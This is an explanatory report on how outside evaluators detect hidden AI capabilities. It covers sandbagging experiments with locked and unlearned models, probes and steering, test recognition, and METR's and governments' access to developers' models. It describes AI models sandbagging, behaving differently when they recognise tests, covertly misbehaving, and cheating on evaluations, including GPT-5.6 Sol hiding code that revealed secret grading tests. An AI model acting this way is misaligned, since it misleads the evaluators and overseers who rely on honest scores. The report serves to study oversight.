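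For some models, the training also has to be on the right task. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, gained 17 points on the hacking test after training on a science question, but Oak gained nothing on that test from training on other tasks. An evaluator who suspects a narrow gap in a model's knowledge of pathogens may therefore need a correct example of dangerous work with pathogens. Such examples are hard to get, and for the most capable model in a field there may be no stronger model to write them.

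In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and training on a larger set of models. They used unlearning, training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge, to suppress what Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew about hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved versions at several stages, and added one model from earlier research, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which altered the model's internal activity or its weights. Their fine-tuning used at most 128 examples.

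The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The results for four of the unlearning methods were:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best score with prompts | Best score with tampering | Share recovered with prompts | Share recovered with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | All |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
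| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

With the other four methods, prompts recovered 2–18% of the hidden ability and tampering recovered 84–93%. If recovering at least half of an ability counts as finding it, testers found it in none of the eight cases with prompts and in seven with tampering. Some of the prompt methods used the model's internals to search for effective wording, so an ordinary user would probably have done worse.

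These rates can replace the guesses in the earlier calculation about failed tests. Someone who first puts the chance that a model has a hidden ability at 50% should hardly change that estimate after prompts fail to reveal one. If tampering finds seven in eight such abilities and raises no false alarms, a failed tampering test should lower the estimate to 11%. This figure is rough because it rests on eight cases built from one small model.

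The exception, Tamper Attack Resistance, also badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently, so the model may have lost its biology knowledge. For six of the eight methods, a single training update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. That seems too little training to teach the model biology from scratch.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied private prompt attacks that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60. Trying many methods helped less than their number suggests, because related methods tended to succeed or fail on the same models. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the results, so eleven failed methods are much weaker evidence than eleven independent failures would be.

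### Looking inside the model

Someone who can see a model's internal activity may notice sandbagging without an example of the right answer. In AISI's game, the searchers used probes, which are simple statistical tests for a particular pattern in that activity. They trained each probe on the difference between a model's activity when it was told to act as an honest character and when it was told to act as a dishonest one. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, a sign of possible sandbagging that reading transcripts had not revealed.

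The searchers had some reason for not trusting these readings enough to act on them. Baobab's habit of using double negatives set off its probe, although Baobab was honest. The probe for Oak didn't respond properly even when the team told Oak to underperform, so they rightly ignored it. Another set of probes, trained after the game on examples of sandbagging, detected Cedar's sandbagging on some tests but missed Oak's.

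Adding random noise to a model's weights is a cruder method. The noise may disrupt whatever makes the model underperform before it damages the underlying ability, which would raise the score. Taylor and colleagues found that the best score under noise was on average 9.4% higher than normal on tasks where a model sandbagged, and 3.8% higher on tasks where it performed well. From a normal score of 50%, a sandbagging model would rise to about 55%, and one that was not sandbagging to about 52%. Results within each group varied by more than the difference between the two averages, so a tester could easily mistake a sandbagging model for an honest one, or the reverse. Scores had typically doubled for models that were only instructed to sandbag.

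Two experiments from 2026 changed specific parts of the model instead. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, worked with three models of 7–8 billion parameters that hid their ability to answer school science questions. Using 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging runs, they found the direction in which the model's internal activity shifted when it sandbagged, and they shifted it back at a single layer. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

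It failed at every layer on models altered by a more thorough method called circuit breaking. Tan and colleagues could restore those models too by replaying internal activity recorded while the model read its password. The password's exact wording mattered little, but they started with one that worked.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, under instructions that gave them an incentive to answer exam questions wrongly. They identified the attention heads, the components that pass information between words in a text, whose connections to their usual group weakened most when the model sandbagged. Switching off those heads recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off random ones, though the gain varied by model.

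The method beat the average of every random comparison in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads. It reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. Because the 16 results come from only four models, they are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, but the effect held across different designs.

Each experiment began with the same model in both an honest and a sandbagging state. An outside evaluator who could put a suspicious model into its honest state could measure the ability there. Otherwise, the evaluator might tell the model to sandbag and look for the parts involved, hoping that the same parts matter when it sandbags without instructions. The probes that missed Oak depended on a similar assumption, though their examples came from a different model.

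### Models that recognise tests

A model might also underperform without anyone planning it if it can tell when it is being tested, as the software in some Volkswagen cars could during emissions tests. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also calls its ways of measuring this imperfect. It accepts that a model could lower its performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of being deployed or to be monitored less.

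Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic by basing them on records of real internal work. It doesn't want to depend on these tests alone, so it also monitors models after release. Monitoring can catch a model doing something it failed to do in a test, but only after someone has asked the model to do it.

Measurements of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on what evaluators examine. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's written reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while an analysis of the model's internal activity showed signs of test recognition 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites these figures, along with a later Anthropic method that found such signs 16% of the time. Someone who could read only the model's answers would have had even less evidence of test recognition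 than the written reasoning provided.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through a task. o3's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

That experiment measured behaviour, and a model that behaves better when watched doesn't necessarily score worse on a hacking test. Apollo Research reports that leading models have underperformed on capability tests for strategic reasons, but only in scenarios set up to study such behaviour. To find out how much a model's capability score drops when it recognises a test, an evaluator would have to run the same test with and without that recognition suppressed and compare the results. In OpenAI's Hugging Face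 incident, models made extensive efforts to raise their scores on a hacking test, so how models respond to being tested can inflate a result as well as lower it.

### What deeper access would add

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Greenblatt and colleagues credit them with the point that fine-tuning can avoid some of the failures of prompting. Apollo Research goes further and thinks evaluators should get the model's full written reasoning, permission to fine-tune it, versions with reduced safeguards, and access to its internal activity. It also thinks that if a developer can suppress a model's ability to recognize tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Apollo Research carries out evaluations for the leading developers and would benefit from this access, so each request is worth checking against the experiments.

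Fine-tuning is the best-supported way to recover hidden abilities. It recovered far more than prompting in almost every comparison, often with very few examples. It also doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights or show anyone the internals, because the developer could run the training on its own servers and let the evaluator supply the examples and test the result.

The case for seeing a model's internal activity is more mixed. In AISI's game, it gave the best clue to Cedar before training began, but it also produced false alarms and missed Oak. Seeing internal activity would help an evaluator decide which results to distrust and where to spend limited training time. On present evidence, a probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden abilities.

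Versions with reduced safeguards address refusals, which are a different problem from sandbagging. When the searchers trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, test scores didn't improve, and on most tasks they fell. Earlier experiments had recovered hidden abilities this way, often using training material closer to the test. An evaluator still needs such a version to measure an ability that refusals block, but can't assume that it won't sandbag.

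Written reasoning would have revealed little about Cedar or Oak, because they had learned when to underperform and didn't need to think it through. A model that has to work out for itself whether it is being tested and which questions to get wrong may show this in its reasoning. Access to such a model's reasoning could help evaluators more than these experiments suggest.

### How far the results carry over

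Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to copy strong answers whenever the password appeared, which may have kept the ability close to the surface. They also added the locks after the models' main training. Tiny models that they built with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that success with an easily unlocked model may show only that the lock was weak.

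A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might adapt to the testing by performing well on the tasks it was being trained on while still underperforming on others. Locked models follow a fixed rule, so experiments on them can't show whether fine-tuning would still reveal the hidden abilities of a model that adapted in this way.

In other ways the experiments may be too hard. AISI's first team was trying to fool the second, as a dishonest developer might, but in most ordinary cases of underperformance nobody is trying to fool the evaluators. A model may do badly because the prompt is confusing or its training left it with an unhelpful habit, and a better prompt may be enough to fix the problem. The high failure rate of prompts in the game therefore doesn't mean that prompts miss most abilities in models nobody has tampered with.

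AISI also tested only ten models, with one team of searchers, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues say this sample is too small to estimate a detection rate. The 2026 experiments used open-weight models of no more than 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading models in ability, and tested them on questions with clear right answers. For open-ended research projects, it is harder to find good examples or even to agree on whether a model has done the work well.

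None of these experiments measured abilities that appear only with better tools. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as hidden only if some reasonable prompt could bring it out. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on excellent examples and still miss a gain like the one the Naptime harness gave GPT-4 Turbo.

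## Tests and reviews that use the developer's private information

A developer can remove several obstacles that keep outside evaluators from measuring a model properly. It can give them access to a version that doesn't refuse requests, show them the model's full written reasoning, recommend a harness, and tell them whether its own results match theirs. METR has received this kind of help from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its reports are detailed enough to show how useful the help was.

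### METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Over two weeks in November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for long programming jobs. METR gave the model 170 tasks and fitted a curve to the results, as it had with DeepSeek-R1. The estimated 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was slightly shorter, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

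METR then looked for reasons why the estimate might be much too low, and recalculated it where it could:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None (cheating counts as failure) | 2 h 42 min |
| Count cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Make both of these changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex harness instead of METR's | Under 1 h |

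An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff decided that 14 of them were actual cheating. Those 14 runs, less than 4% of the total, changed the estimate by more than an hour.

The seven faulty tasks either assumed tools that METR's agent didn't have or gave ambiguous instructions. METR found them by reading only failed runs, so excluding them was almost certain to raise the estimate. Excluding them also raised GPT-5's estimate by about the same proportion, 28%, so the faulty tasks had not hidden a big improvement over GPT-5.

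The Codex harness's poor result is surprising because OpenAI built it for its own coding models. METR suspects that the harness suits a different kind of work, and warns that it couldn't run the two harnesses on exactly the same tasks. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, more than it had allowed before, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

A set of tasks can be too easy to measure a long horizon. To check for this, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task, and got about 10 hours. This is an overestimate, since it uses whichever agent was luckiest on each task, but it suggests that the tasks could have measured a horizon well above the model's 2 hours 42 minutes.

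None of the upward revisions moved the estimate outside the original confidence interval. But METR could revise only what it could see, and it had to ask OpenAI about the rest.

### Five assumptions that METR could not check

METR also assessed whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous over the following six months. It extrapolated from past growth in models' time horizons, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most ways of doing this calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold, or to get money and computers and keep itself running without people.

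Both the estimate and the forecast depended on facts that only OpenAI knew. METR had relied on an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 earlier in 2025, and it sent OpenAI a similar list of questions about the new model. METR published a summary of the answers, said it had not verified them, and assumed for its assessment that they were true. The last column below shows what would follow if they weren't.

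| METR's assumption | What OpenAI told METR | If the assurance is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not teach the model to hide information or mislead METR | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to disguise bad intentions in its reasoning | The estimate may be far too low, and innocent-looking reasoning proves little |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured abilities fit the trend in training compute, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR would expect | METR loses much of its case against sandbagging |
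| METR's results agree with OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them, and has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The estimate is only a lower bound, and the forecast starts too low |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight covers security-critical work | The model could have tampered with evidence from OpenAI, but METR's own scores stand |
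| The 20-hour limit on the forecast is reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about it | The forecast fails, but the estimate for the current model stands |

The assurance about elicitation techniques matters most for capability. If the model's true horizon was 4 hours, about 50% longer than METR's estimate, the worst case would rise in proportion, to 20 hours. One good harness that OpenAI hadn't mentioned might lengthen the horizon that much. The model still wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since METR thought that even a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes was far from worrying.

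OpenAI's answers could also have been truthful and still left METR misinformed. OpenAI promised to share techniques "known to drastically improve performance", which excludes techniques that helped moderately or that nobody had found. A careless or narrow answer seems more likely than a lie, because many employees would be able to recognise a lie. OpenAI returned the most important answers within five days.

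METR checked for sandbagging itself. It examined the model's reasoning in 81 runs and found no sign of sandbagging, but only 31 of those runs came from tasks of the kind used for the time horizon. If the model sandbagged in 5% of such runs and METR's monitor caught 79% of the cases, as it had with artificial examples, the monitor would still find nothing in 31 runs about 29% of the time. The check also works only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise its reasoning, so it depends on one of OpenAI's assurances.

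Some of METR's findings don't depend on any assurance. The model completed long programming tasks, but it failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours. A large hidden jump in ability was also less likely because the model was similar to GPT-5, which the public had been using for months.

### Deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR more in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, the raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. But it ended up with a much less certain estimate:

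| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success made the estimate at least 24 times as long for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 1.4 times as long for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested in its usual harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

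No way of scoring these runs is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no results for several of its longest tasks, which are needed to distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 100. The top of that confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

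METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support it. An evaluator that falls back on the developer's scores can't verify them any better than a reader of the system card can, unless it can inspect how the developer got them. The trend is independent of OpenAI, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular model has departed from it, which is the case evaluators most want to catch.

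More access to the same model wouldn't have helped much here. METR needed long tasks that are hard to cheat on, and those take time to write whether or not a developer cooperates. The raw reasoning may have made the cheating easier to spot, but it couldn't show what Sol would have scored without cheating.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

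METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. So even if every respondent chose it, the survey couldn't show that the chance was very low.

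Five of the 16 initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers were already reassuring. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that an employee may feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey.

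The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that a more capable model would trigger. Staff were told that their answers were one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached that level. The central question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought wording like this could nudge people towards low answers. It also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately at all, because software developers in its own experiments had been poor judges of how much AI affected their work.

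Anthropic had also written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR objected to this miscount in its original review, then removed the objection from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR's broader objection to the argument was that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. Ruling out full automation therefore didn't rule out the danger that concerned Anthropic. METR also wanted some evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

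Anthropic gave METR private information about internal monitoring, a combined index of benchmark scores, and typical mistakes that Opus 4.6 made. METR called this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough to show that it was very low. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of outside evidence from its own tests of the model and from months of public use without credible reports of automated research.

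Here METR needed outside tests to support the developer's information, the reverse of its OpenAI evaluations. But it could use months of public experience only because it finished its review in spring 2026, well after the release. METR said that with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested tracking how quickly the company's algorithms become more efficient, which would be harder for employees' impressions to distort.

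### Which version, and for how long

AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network attack. The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10. An evaluator with access to only the earlier version could have reported its result accurately and still misled readers about the newer one.

The difference could also be luck. If two equally good versions succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, chance would split the successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. So evaluators need to know exactly which version they have, and they need enough time to run it more than ten times.

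METR had trouble testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one checkpoint of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run the tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. An outsider testing through an ordinary account might never have heard about the bug.

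Two weeks was longer than usual at the time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they seldom have time to build a harness for the new model, write new tasks or repeat failed runs.

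A longer testing period also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model. After 20 days, the version being tested can differ a good deal from the one customers will get.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
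|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters switched off | System prompt, hazardous subjects in the training data, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of the filters | Detailed test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
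| AL3 | White-box: viewing and changing internal activity, training towards a custom goal | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, design of the harness | More than 20 business days |

On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still black-box, even though it included a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning. In the experiments on hidden abilities, fine-tuning recovered far more than prompting did, and fine-tuning requires at least AL2 access. Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could offer AL2 now. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

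The three dimensions can't fully replace one another. An evaluator who has every training document but no white-box access may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Extra information is also of little use to a team that has five days to read it. But more of one form of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, if a developer reveals the probability of each possible word, the evaluator needs fewer samples to get an equally precise result, which helps when time is short.

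### Who decides what the public reads

METR did both OpenAI evaluations under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the reports. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential material. METR says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public access. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat its reports as robust oversight.

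Redactions can remove what readers need to judge an assurance. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a reply on the forum LessWrong. They included the exact wording of the assurance checklist, where a word such as "directly" or "drastically" could matter a great deal. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its February Risk Report. It didn't use that right or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

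A company's veto over publication makes every published review harder to interpret, even if the veto has never been used. Suppose 30 of 100 reviews would be unfavourable and companies blocked half of those. Readers would then see 85 reviews, 18% of them unfavourable. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic blocked a METR report, but readers couldn't expect to see any if the company had also kept the evaluation secret.

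METR obtained better terms for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact or anonymise information that concerned it. Until it approved the use of its information, each could also have left the project without any announcement.

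METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers or regulators might have found them useful. One reader commented that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need METR.

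### Security, staff time and technical remedies

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A leaked list of weaknesses in a model's filters would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

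Staff time is another constraint. The developer's employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and adopting common standards so that the parties don't have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch.

Most of the proposed security measures are familiar from other industries. A company can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, log every file they open, and show them the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. It can also run some tests of the model's internal activity on its own servers, as it could with fine-tuning.

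Other remedies are further from routine use. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where an evaluator could run secret questions on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. This would also help evaluators such as AISI, which doesn't want companies to log its tests. In November 2025, METR had to accept that OpenAI might log its tests, because OpenAI didn't guarantee that it would keep no data from the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that showed its reasoning. Enclaves currently need all parties to be online at once, and Charnock and colleagues say that privacy tools in general must become more efficient on large computations.

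A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a score came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. Such proofs could replace some developer assurances, but not the most important ones that OpenAI gave METR. A proof about one computation can't show that the company has no contradictory result elsewhere, or that its engineers haven't found a better harness. To check claims like those, evaluators have to search the company's records and talk to its staff.

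### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company. By the end of November both companies had announced arrangements, but the terms were very different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes,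 but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

This goes well beyond the terms of METR's spring review. How much readers learn will depend on how Anthropic applies the categories, since it redacted much of the key evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while evaluators at a middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Some caution is reasonable with biology, but the approval requirement gives outsiders the weakest right to report on one of the dangers they find hardest to test themselves.

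Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture and is paying for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do careful work, but it has more to lose from a damaging report than an evaluator that has no other business with Anthropic.

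OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Goodfire's work could give an outsider rare white-box access to a closed model. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles contract work more than an audit, as thezvi remarks.

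Apollo Research can question only employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. So a finding that starts with an employee may reach the public as another developer assurance. But if OpenAI refuses to attest to something, the agreement lets Apollo Research say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that OpenAI was asked, so they can learn more from its silence.

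Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

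Staff also have to feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

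The new programmes may reveal less about what models can do than about other risks. OpenAI's first assessments cover safeguards and alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. That is a good reason to watch training closely, but doing so won't show how much a released model could help with a pathogen.

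Evaluators could use the same access to answer questions about capability if the companies let them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For METR's checklist, evaluators would search OpenAI's test records for contradictory results and ask its engineers which harness they use themselves. None of the four assessments that OpenAI has announced includes such a search.

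## What governments can demand, and what they have obtained

The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic see what the companies have agreed to show them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, has been able to demand information from AI developers and test their models without their agreement, and to fine companies that refuse or mislead it. Three American states have passed narrower laws. The US federal government tests models before release with the developers' consent, and keeps much of that process secret.

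### The European Union's powers, step by step

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they tested each model and what they found. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

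Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A developer that never looked for a dangerous ability may therefore have broken the law even if it gave the AI Office every document it had.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. The AI Office had already been holding these dialogues for a year when its enforcement powers took effect.

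As a next step, the Commission can request information under Article 91, including the documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request could cover failed runs, transcripts and harness designs, which a developer might leave out of its formal documentation.

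Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access through an API (the interface that programs use to reach a model) or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

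Article 92 doesn't mention versions without safeguards or permission to fine-tune. Both seem to count as appropriate technical means, because many tests of dangerous abilities would otherwise measure refusals. But a company could argue that the article covers only the model it sells. A draft of the Commission's procedural rules also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. With the weights, the AI Office could do its own fine-tuning, which recovered hidden abilities far better than prompting did.

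Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently ignored a request, answered one misleadingly or refused access to a model. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum fine is €600 million. A developer that truthfully reports a low score from a poor harness may not have answered misleadingly, though the AI Office could argue that its testing fell short of the state of the art. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market.

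### "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model. Most developers of the largest models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to meet the Act's duties. The Code calls for developers to use independent evaluators with appropriate access, in addition to their own staff.

The Code defines "appropriate" roughly as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk in question, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The Code's examples of what evaluators may need include a model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator looking for hidden knowledge of pathogens could make a good case for all three, but the Code doesn't guarantee them.

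The developer chooses the evaluators and initially judges what they need. It can also release a model without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office can disagree later, but by then the model may be on sale.

### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more plausible because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

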